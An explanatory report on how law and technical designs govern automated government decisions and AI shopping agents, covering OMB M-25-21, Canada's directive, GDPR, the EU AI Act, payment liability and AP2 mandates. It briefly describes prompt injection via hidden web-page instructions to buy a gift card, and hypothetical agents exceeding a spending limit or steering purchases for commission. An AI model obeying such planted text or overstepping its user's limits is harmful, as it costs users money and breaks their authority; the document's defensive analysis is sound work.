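In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues the main rules on civilian agencies' use of AI. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum usually called M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services.

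Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding whether a person stays eligible for a benefit and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the classification at any time.

Before deployment, the agency must test the system, if necessary by running test cases through a vendor's product and observing the output. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when to reassess. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and then an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies are to give that power to officials at the "lowest appropriate level". Nobody outside the agency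 has to approve the system, whereas an autonomous weapon needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

The agency keeps a central list of its high-impact uses and publishes an annual inventory of its AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

The chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden administration's memo already allowed waivers, but the explicit duty to disclose them is new. The second ground is broad enough that an agency that depends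 on a fraud model could argue that pausing it for tests would impede critical operations.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This is a clearer duty to stop than anything in the Pentagon's weapons directive, but the memorandum does not specify which official must act on it. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant presumably cannot enforce the duty in court.

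None of this applies to the debt program in the benefits example, because M-25-21 does not count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Even a very simple statistical model would count, because the memorandum expressly does not exempt systems for lack of complexity. Coverage therefore depends on how the software works, although a wrong demand harms a claimant just as much when a simple rule produced it.

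### Canada: the score decides who must approve

Canada avoids that gap because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. A program that applies an age limit written in the regulations is not covered. The debt program probably would be, because treating a mismatch as a debt requires a judgement that is not set out in any regulation.

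The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and older ones that the institutions change significantly. It does not cover the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under its own statute, so it would not help a Canadian taxpayer in Pintarich's position.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else the department's head names, must complete an impact assessment before the system goes live. The current questionnaire, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum gives the level:

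| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | May be the system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | May be the system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. Canada's government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The assessment tool, updated in May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

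Departments that earn at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from the risk score. Suppose a fraud model scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. With 62 mitigation points, the department can reduce the 95 to about 81, or 48%, which moves the model down to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the model could then suspend payments without a person making the final decision. The department answers the questionnaire itself. Under the instructions, it should choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know an answer, so an unknown risk gets the lowest score.

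Publication partly makes up for this. The department must publish the assessment. From Level II upward, outside experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their findings or a summary. The government must keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outside auditors examine it. The questionnaire includes a question on whether the project needs new legal authority, and the department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. An honest answer to that question could stop a debt program with no statutory basis before anyone builds it.

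Stopping a system that is already running gets less attention. Departments must monitor outcomes and, under the 2023 text, record the system's decisions. Unlike the American rules, that text does not require them to discontinue a system that breaks the rules. The Treasury Board may choose to impose any consequence that federal financial law allows.

### European data protection law and SCHUFA

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, regulates automated decisions more than the technology behind them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will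 nearly always need the third exception, so the legislature usually decides whether the agency may automate a decision.

Nobody licenses the system in advance. Before large-scale automated evaluation of people begins, the agency itself must assess the risks to their rights, and it must consult the data protection regulator if the risk stays high despite its precautions. The agency keeps records of its data processing, and people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. The regulator can restrict or ban the processing. Individuals can also go to court, an option M-25-21 does not provide.

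The word "solely" seems to let government agencies avoid the rule by having an official sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that it supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the outcome, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

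The ruling concerned two private companies and a loan, so it does not directly settle the case of an agency that builds a model for its own staff. But its reasoning is hard to limit to banks, since a claimant whose benefit stops because of a score needs an explanation as much as a rejected borrower does.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided that people learn of the decision, can object to it and can have a human intervene. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which would often include decisions on disability claims. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so approval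 without review should not be enough, but ministers can specify by regulation what qualifies.

### The EU AI Act: duties for agencies, and none for armies

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds rules based on a system's purpose. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Legislators had a recent example in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Systems that do only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from this category, unless they profile individuals, as fraud-scoring systems do.

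The provider approves its own system in most of these cases. It checks the design against the Act's requirements, declares that it complies and registers it in an EU database. The agency must also register its use of the system. Before first use, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who will be affected, what could harm them, how staff will supervise the system and what happens if things go wrong. The agency sends the results to the national regulator.

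The Act requires the agency to appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and the system's design must let them disregard or override its output or stop the system. The agency must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. The regulator can order the system off the market.

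These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Until the duties apply, European claimants must rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

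The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. A loitering munition therefore needs no rights assessment, but the Act would cover a defence ministry's use of the same model to process veterans' pensions. The United States and Canada also exclude national security systems from their civilian rules, so how an agency labels a system can determine which safeguards apply.

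### One flagged claim, two regimes

Suppose a machine-learning model scores every disability claim from 0 to 100 for suspected fraud. The agency could use the score in three ways, and the classification under M-25-21 and Article 22 of the GDPR would differ:

| How the agency uses the score | M-25-21 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment stops automatically above 90 | High-impact | Solely automated; needs a law authorising it |
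| A caseworker signs each suspension but almost always follows the score | High-impact | Outside on its face; probably inside after SCHUFA |
| The score only sets the order in which caseworkers investigate | Agency can argue in writing that it is not a principal basis | Probably outside; the rest of the GDPR applies |

Under the American rules, an agency that adds a signature must still test the model, assess its impact and find an official willing to accept the risk, because the score remains a principal basis for stopping payments. To be exempt from these requirements, the agency would have to show that caseworkers decide mainly on something else.

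In Europe the signature matters much more. In the first arrangement, the agency needs a statute that authorises automatic suspension and protects the claimant. In the second, it can say that a caseworker decided. If caseworkers spend two minutes on each file and sign 990 of every 1,000 suspensions the model proposes, a court could well find that they draw strongly on the score. If they phone claimants, check medical evidence and reject 300 of every 1,000, the agency has a much better case. But a claimant sees only a single letter with a caseworker's name at the bottom. The approval rate and the time spent per file are in the agency's records, and unless the claimant, a regulator or a court obtains them, the classification will probably depend on the signature.

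## Commercial rules: who authorises an agent to buy, sell or contract

Shoppers need nobody's permission to let software spend their own money, because private buyers can generally do whatever the law does not forbid. A benefits agency, by contrast, needs a statute before it can let a program decide cases. Commercial law mostly applies after a purchase has gone wrong and somebody has to pay for it.

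Suppose the shopping agent with the $120 limit buys running shoes for $180. The shop receives a valid order and a working card number, so it ships the shoes. The buyer wanted running shoes and gave the agent the card, but never agreed to that price.

### Why software is not a legal agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that in law, an agent is a person with authority to create legal relations between someone else, called the principal, and third parties. Under the standard American definition, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes, the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. From then on, the agent must act only for the principal's benefit. A program cannot agree to anything, and nobody can sue it for breaching that duty.

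*Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. A few scholars disagree, including Chopra and White, who suggested that the law could treat AI agents as "constructive agents".

Whether the software is classed as a legal agent or a tool affects who pays. Principals who want to escape a contract often argue that their agent exceeded its authority, an argument that people who use a tool cannot make. If the shopping agent were a legal agent, the buyer could say that its authority stopped at $120, and a company whose sales bot offered an absurd discount could make a similar argument to its customer. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks agency law stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent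 authority.

American statutes on electronic transactions take the tool approach. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" to include programs that act "without review or action by an individual", which could include AI shopping agents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 14, as published by the Maine Legislature, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The shoe order can therefore be binding even though neither the buyer nor anyone at the shop looked at it.

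Section 14 of UETA does not settle whose contract it is. Another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' official comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. The drafters also anticipated autonomous programs and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 upholds machine-made contracts only if the machine's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish's company magazine article *The Load Bearing Word* points out that the Act never explains what makes an action attributable. A buyer who chose the agent, gave it a card and told it to shop would struggle to argue that the agent's order was someone else's.

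### Apparent authority and mistakes

The shop could well win even if a court treated the program as a legal agent. Apparent authority arises when a principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that an agent has authority. A shop that sees the customer's own account and stored card, and no sign of a spending limit, has good grounds for that belief. The customer's private instruction to stop at $120 does not change this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that without such a rule, principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones.

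The shop's position is much weaker if it knew about the limit. Some payment protocols can give the shop a signed record of the buyer's instructions. If that record showed a $120 cap, the shop could hardly claim that it reasonably relied on a $180 order.

If an individual makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent, and the system offers no reasonable way to correct it, UETA may also let them undo the transaction, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes. A shopper who types 11 pairs of shoes instead of 1, on a website with no confirmation page, could cancel by telling the seller promptly and sending the shoes back unused. But when the buyer's own program makes the mistake, the buyer has to rely on ordinary contract law, which rarely excuses a mistake that the other side had no reason to notice. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had to honour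 most of the trades that its faulty software made in 2012.

Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for the software that talks to their customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

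In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and what the same flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

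The ruling is narrow. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada carelessly made a false statement and a customer reasonably relied on it, but did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, since it never explained its argument about liability and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The decision does not bind other courts or cover a customer's own agent, but it suggests that judges will be unsympathetic to anyone who blames their own software.

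### Who pays for the $180 shoes

Under contract law, the buyer probably owes the full $180. The easiest solution is to return the shoes. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can send back most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, while Americans usually depend on the shop's policy. Return rights and shop policies aren't much help if the agent has bought a non-refundable flight.

If the shop refuses a refund, the buyer can complain to the bank. American law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments, typically at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards if the consumer gives adequate notice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The test for whether a payment was unauthorised depends on how the agent paid.

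Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, sets the test for debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. An agent that ignored its limit seems to have lacked actual authority, but the buyer did receive a pair of shoes. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the law presumes such a payment authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. A buyer who tells the agent to stop must therefore also tell the bank to be protected.

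Banks must also correct certain "errors", including incorrect transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes. That seems unlikely in the shoe case, because the mistake was in the order and the bank transferred exactly the amount the shop charged.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, where a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That is easier for the bank to show. But the law also lets consumers dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A buyer who sends the shoes straight back therefore has a better chance of recovering the money with a credit card than with a debit card. Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant, not the bank, then bears the loss.

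Businesses have less protection. If a company's purchasing agent wires $180,000 to a supplier instead of $120,000, state law generally makes the company pay, even if nobody authorised the payment, provided the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed in advance.

Card networks such as Visa run their own dispute systems, in which the buyer's bank can reclaim the money from the merchant's bank through a chargeback. Visa's October 2026 rules added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow, a company that sells dispute services. The buyer must therefore fit the complaint into an existing category, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and neither covers an agent paying too much for a pair of shoes.

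The merchant can contest the chargeback. According to Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*, many such disputes are likely to depend on what each side can prove. The merchant has the order and proof of delivery, but the record of the $120 instruction is probably with the company that runs the agent, which may be reluctant to reveal its product's mistake.

The buyer's last option is a claim against that company. Goodwin thinks the real risk lies here, since current law does not settle what a platform owes a user whose agent exceeded its instructions. The buyer could sue for breach of contract, but hardly anyone would do so over $60, and the platform's terms may well limit its liability.

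### Permitted in general, unwanted in particular

Payment law has two categories, authorised and unauthorised, and an agent's purchase that departs from the buyer's instructions fits neither comfortably. *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written*, an article by the payment company Worldpay, argues that Regulation E has no category for a buyer who asked for something cheap and got something expensive. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises the question of what happens when an agent orders the wrong item or quantity. The CBA, a trade association for American retail banks, calls the law's application to agents' payments uncertain.

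Goodwin disagrees, at least about disputes between customers and banks, which it considers largely settled. This seems right for the shoes, because Regulation E gives an answer, though many buyers would think it unfair.

Fraud is a harder case. A web page might contain hidden instructions for the agent to buy a $180 gift card and send the code to the page's owner. Under the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief made it with login details obtained by fraud. But the page's owner never had the login details, which the consumer had willingly given to the agent. If the owner counts as the person who made the transfer, the bank must refund it, but if the decision depends on the agent's access, the consumer may have to pay. The relevant guidance dates from 2021 and does not deal with AI agents.

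European payment law's rules on strong customer authentication require two independent proofs of the payer's identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. Someone who authenticates once, when setting up an agent, cannot know what it will pay for shoes three weeks later. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests some workarounds, such as a customer's list of trusted merchants who can be paid without further authentication. These would let the payment go through, but they do not establish that the customer agreed to pay $180 for the shoes. The article found no specific UK guidance on who is liable.

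### Limits that others set first

Several companies restrict what the agent may do before the user types a word. The limits below are illustrative.

| Source of the limit | What it might restrict | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage policy | No purchases of weapons | The AI company |
| Operator's settings | Approved shops only; confirmation above $100 | The firm running the shopping service |
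| Merchant's or platform's terms | No automated tools without written consent | The merchant or platform |
| Payment conditions | Registered agent platforms only | The card network or the bank |
| User's instruction | Running shoes, up to $120 | The user |

Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user has authorised, and keep records. A platform that complies probably avoids network fines, but its customers can still sue it. Banks can also restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that such private choices will determine how agents' purchases are classified and disputed long before courts or legislatures do.

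No layer generally outranks the others, because each belongs to a separate contract between different parties. In practice the strictest limit prevails, because the AI model can refuse, the merchant can block the agent and the bank can decline the payment. Like a commander using an approved weapon, a user can narrow an agent's scope but not widen it. If the user allows agents but the merchant forbids them, the purchase fails as soon as the merchant detects the agent. If the order goes through undetected, the breach of the merchant's terms does not by itself make the payment unauthorised.

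Legislation can override these contracts. Many shopping platforms forbid automated tools, and Amazon has sued Perplexity, maker of the Comet shopping agent, over access to its site. In *Agentic Commerce*, Olu A (2026) suggests that a blanket ban may be an unfair term under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 if it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Olu A knew of no customer who had formally challenged such a ban, and accepts that platforms have a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, particularly because they usually have no contract with the agent's supplier and so cannot make it cover their losses.

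Users may not hear about changes to these limits. AI companies and merchants often reserve the right to revise their terms, although consumer law may require notice or a valid reason. A provider can also update its model so that it refuses a purchase it would have made the day before. Cardholders are not party to card-network rules, which bind banks, merchants and payment companies, so a rule the buyer has never seen could stop an agent from placing a regular grocery order.

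### What regulators have done

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes industry standards and open protocols and includes research on agents' security and identity. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about how organisations could identify software agents and control what they may access. This work could make it easier to prove which agent placed an order and for whom. But NIST's standards are voluntary and cannot settle who must pay for an agent's purchase. That would take a change to the payment rules, and neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed one by March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

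Britain's competition, financial, privacy and communications regulators issued a joint statement on agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They welcome agents that buy things for people, but they want businesses to consider how a consumer gives an agent permission, how the agent discloses commercial interests, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that several of them published further statements around the start of December, largely in response to the launch of a new AI assistant in the UK. They say existing consumer law already applies.

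The forum's report on AI and consumers cites a survey in which 66% of people trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Many buyers would therefore probably choose to confirm each purchase, though they may behave differently once the agent is convenient enough.

The EU has gone furthest. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Under Article 26, a company that offers consumers an agent that makes contracts would have to ask them, on first use, whether they want to confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the agent act alone. Consumers could change this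 setting at any time.

The proposal also has a rule on conflicts of interest, which William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose full autonomy. A fully autonomous agent that earns money from a shop would therefore have to ask before buying shoes there, while one funded by subscriptions could buy them without asking.

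*Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends, reports several doubts raised by the law firm Bristows. It is unclear whether a commission due only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" a contract, and how the three settings relate to authorisation under EU payment law. The proposal leaves mistaken purchases to national contract law, so the answer in the shoe case could differ among 27 countries. It would not oblige shops to admit agents, and it does not directly address merchants who manipulate an agent with hidden instructions. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

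### Does the law need new duties for agents?

The argument for relying on existing law is that it already answers most of the questions about the shoes. UETA makes the contract possible, the buyer is responsible for a tool they chose, and payment law assigns the loss. British regulators have so far managed with general consumer law, and *Moffatt* was decided using only an old rule about careless statements. New legal categories could also make matters worse. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that applying agency law to algorithms "needlessly complicates" the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected.

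This is a strong case for protecting merchants, who can rely on an order without investigating the buyer's private instructions, but it is weaker for users. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that a human agent must stay within the authority given, pass on relevant information and keep the principal's property separate. Users are responsible for a program's purchases much as a principal would be, but these duties do not bind the program. They have to fall on the company behind it, whose contract may not include them.

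An agent's disloyalty is the best argument for a new rule because the user may never notice it. Suppose the agent buys a $115 pair from a shop that pays it a commission, when another shop sells the same pair for $95. The purchase is within the $120 limit, so the buyer has authorised it and has no grounds to dispute it with the bank. Under the EU's conflict rule, the buyer would at least learn about the commission. But buyers who have to confirm every purchase may stop reading the disclosures, so the rule works best if it pushes companies towards agents without such conflicts.

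Registration would mainly help identify agents. Visa already requires registration privately, and a public register could extend it to payments outside the card networks. But registration would not make an agent less likely to misread an instruction.

A new liability rule would affect the shoe buyer most directly. If banks had to refund every unwanted purchase, some buyers would blame the agent for purchases they regretted, and the cost would probably fall on merchants or other customers. The agent's provider is better placed to prevent the mistake because it can check the price against the limit before paying. A legislature could make the provider cover the excess, $60 in this case, whenever the record shows a payment above a clear limit. That rule would be much harder to apply to an instruction such as "something nice for my sister, not too expensive".

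## Technical designs for granting, limiting and withdrawing permission

The payment system could have blocked the $180 shoe order that exceeded the buyer's $120 limit, but only if the limit had been stored in a form that software can check. An instruction typed into a chat window is not enough, because only the agent's language model processes it, and the model may misinterpret it.

### Turning an instruction into a credential

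A credential is a digitally signed record of a permission. The grantor signs it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A credential for the running shoes might contain five fields:

| Field | Example | What the checking program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The buyer | The signature and the buyer's public key |
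| Agent | The shopping agent's public key | Proof that the sender holds the matching secret key |
| Allowed action | Buy one pair from a list of running shoes | The items in the order |
| Limit | $120 | The total price |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | The time |

The credential is tied to the agent's key because files are easy to copy. A thief who steals the credential cannot use it without the agent's secret key.

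A key does not prove which model an agent is running. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) worry that someone could register a respectable agent and then swap in a malicious model. They propose adding a fingerprint of the model and a record of its usual behaviour, tying each agent to a responsible person, and limiting the agent's budget and time.

Comparing a price with a limit is easy if both use the same units. *Payment Mandate*, part of the specification for Google's payment protocol AP2, defines the maximum amount in whole cents, but one of its examples sets it at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that confused the two would misread the limit by a factor of 100.

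The allowed action is much harder to write down. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, explains that users state a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it learns more. The permission therefore has to let the agent explore without allowing every step it might find. In the survey's example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but using the hosted service also discloses the records to another company, and that disclosure needs a separate permission.

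Information can also influence an agent without giving it any authority. Someone might write on a web page that the buyer has agreed to pay $180, and the language model might place an order based on that claim. The checking program would still reject the order, because whoever wrote the page does not have the buyer's key.

Some designs never give the agent secrets such as the user's card number. In one that the survey describes, a custodian holds the user's credentials, compares the agent's request with the operation the user approved, and carries out only that operation. An agent that follows a malicious instruction then cannot leak the card number.

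### Passing a permission on

An agent that passes a permission to another agent may narrow it but not widen it, a rule computer scientists call attenuation. Macaroons, a type of token used in some of the surveyed designs, enforce this rule with cryptography. Any holder can add a restriction, and a calculation ties each new restriction to all the earlier ones, so removing one makes the token invalid. The shopping agent could add "this shop only, up to $60" before handing its token to a helper, and the helper could not raise the limit back to $120.

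Attenuation protects only the scope that the grantor started with. Some systems use a language model to select the permissions that match a task. If the model selects too many, the cryptography can work correctly and still pass on a scope that is too broad.

Most online services delegate access with OAuth, the standard that lets an app access someone's account without their password. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that OAuth works poorly for chains of agents. The contents of an OAuth token stay fixed after issue, and a coding agent that passes a task to a ticketing agent needs nested tokens. The paper proposes keeping all delegations in a live graph that the system checks at every request. A delegation could then depend on conditions that change from moment to moment, such as allowing an agent to read an employee's email only while it operates inside the company's network.

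The total permission held by a group of agents can grow even if every handover shrinks the permission passed on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with a budget of 100 units that creates two successors. Each stays within the original limit, yet together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang propose a ledger outside the agents that divides the unspent budget between the successors instead of copying it.

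The same ledger handles updates by retiring the old version and activating the new one in a single step, because a crash between two steps could leave both versions able to spend money. If an operator later restores the old version, it gets a new identity and does not recover the money it has already spent.

Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent may read confidential files and another may send messages outside the company, together they can leak a file that neither could leak alone. Checking each agent separately would miss this. The survey describes a design that keeps a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, though someone has to list those combinations first.

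### Linking each action to its grant

An auditor who finds a $180 purchase in a log needs to know which permission the agent relied on, particularly if the buyer raised the limit from $120 to $200 that afternoon. A useful log entry therefore identifies the action, the agent, the credential, every earlier grant in the chain and the result of the check. Ibrahim and Li's design requires this both while the system runs and for later investigation.

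Designers usually link a log entry to a credential with a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Changing one character of the document changes the code. If the log entry includes the credential's hash, an auditor can tell if someone later substitutes a credential that grants broader permissions. The log should be somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

### A purchase under AP2, message by message

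AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and a payment mandate covers the money. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, from a related shopping protocol, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. (Older descriptions, such as *Agents of Commerce*, refer to intent, cart and payment mandates.)

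Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before any particular order exists, while a closed one covers a single order at a single price. If the buyer of the running shoes goes out and leaves the agent to shop, the messages in AP2's *Flow Examples* run roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, listing acceptable shoes and shops, and an open payment mandate with the $120 maximum.
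2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the buyer both drafts. The buyer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key.
3. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs a record of the items and price, and asks for a mandate.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both include a hash of the merchant's record.
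5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them against each other and creates a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the order fits the buyer's list and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order.
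8. The processor and the merchant send back signed receipts.

If the agent picked the $180 pair, the credential provider should refuse at step 5, before any money moves. A buyer who stays at the screen skips the open mandates and approves the final order directly. The merchant or the credential provider can also bring an absent buyer back by replying that it cannot resolve one of the limits.

These checks rely on text that the agent wrote. If the agent drafts a limit of $1,200 and the buyer approves it without reading, every later check will pass. To try to prevent this, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The checkout mandate also identifies products by number, so the agent must convert a wish such as "comfortable" into a list of shoes, and a program can check only the list.

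AP2's *Agent Authorization* offers two ways to prove that the buyer consented. An outside issuer can give the buyer a credential that works with many agents, or the company that provides the agent can sign on the buyer's behalf. The second option is simpler, but if the agent makes a mistake, the company that provides it is also the one vouching for the buyer's consent. The company must at least keep its signing key where the agent cannot use it.

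AP2 also relies on the agent's good behaviour in one place where it probably should not. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, so that it does not approve several orders for one task. But the same specification calls the agent a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own count of the mandates presented.

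The receipts could help in disputes like those over the shoes, where otherwise only the agent's company might hold the record of the buyer's instruction. An investigator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the mandates, the order and the receipts belong together. The merchant holds a copy of the checkout mandate, while the credential provider and the payment processor can hold the payment mandate with its price limit. Version 0.2 sets no minimum period for keeping these records, and it leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later.

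Standards work on AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online authentication. The documentation includes sample code, which shows that the messages work together but does not show how well the checks work when agents are hostile or buyers are careless.

### Who issues the payment credential, and who can cancel it

Visa and Mastercard both announced agent payment schemes in April 2025 that build on the tokens card networks already use. A token is a substitute card number that works only in set circumstances, such as with one agent. The network issues it with the agreement of the cardholder's bank, and either the network or the bank can suspend it without replacing the card. The cardholder normally has to ask the bank or use the agent's app to have it suspended.

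OpenAI and Stripe launched a protocol in September 2025 in which Stripe, a payment processor, issues a token that works for only one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The company that runs the agent can revoke the token, and the buyer's bank can still decline the charge.

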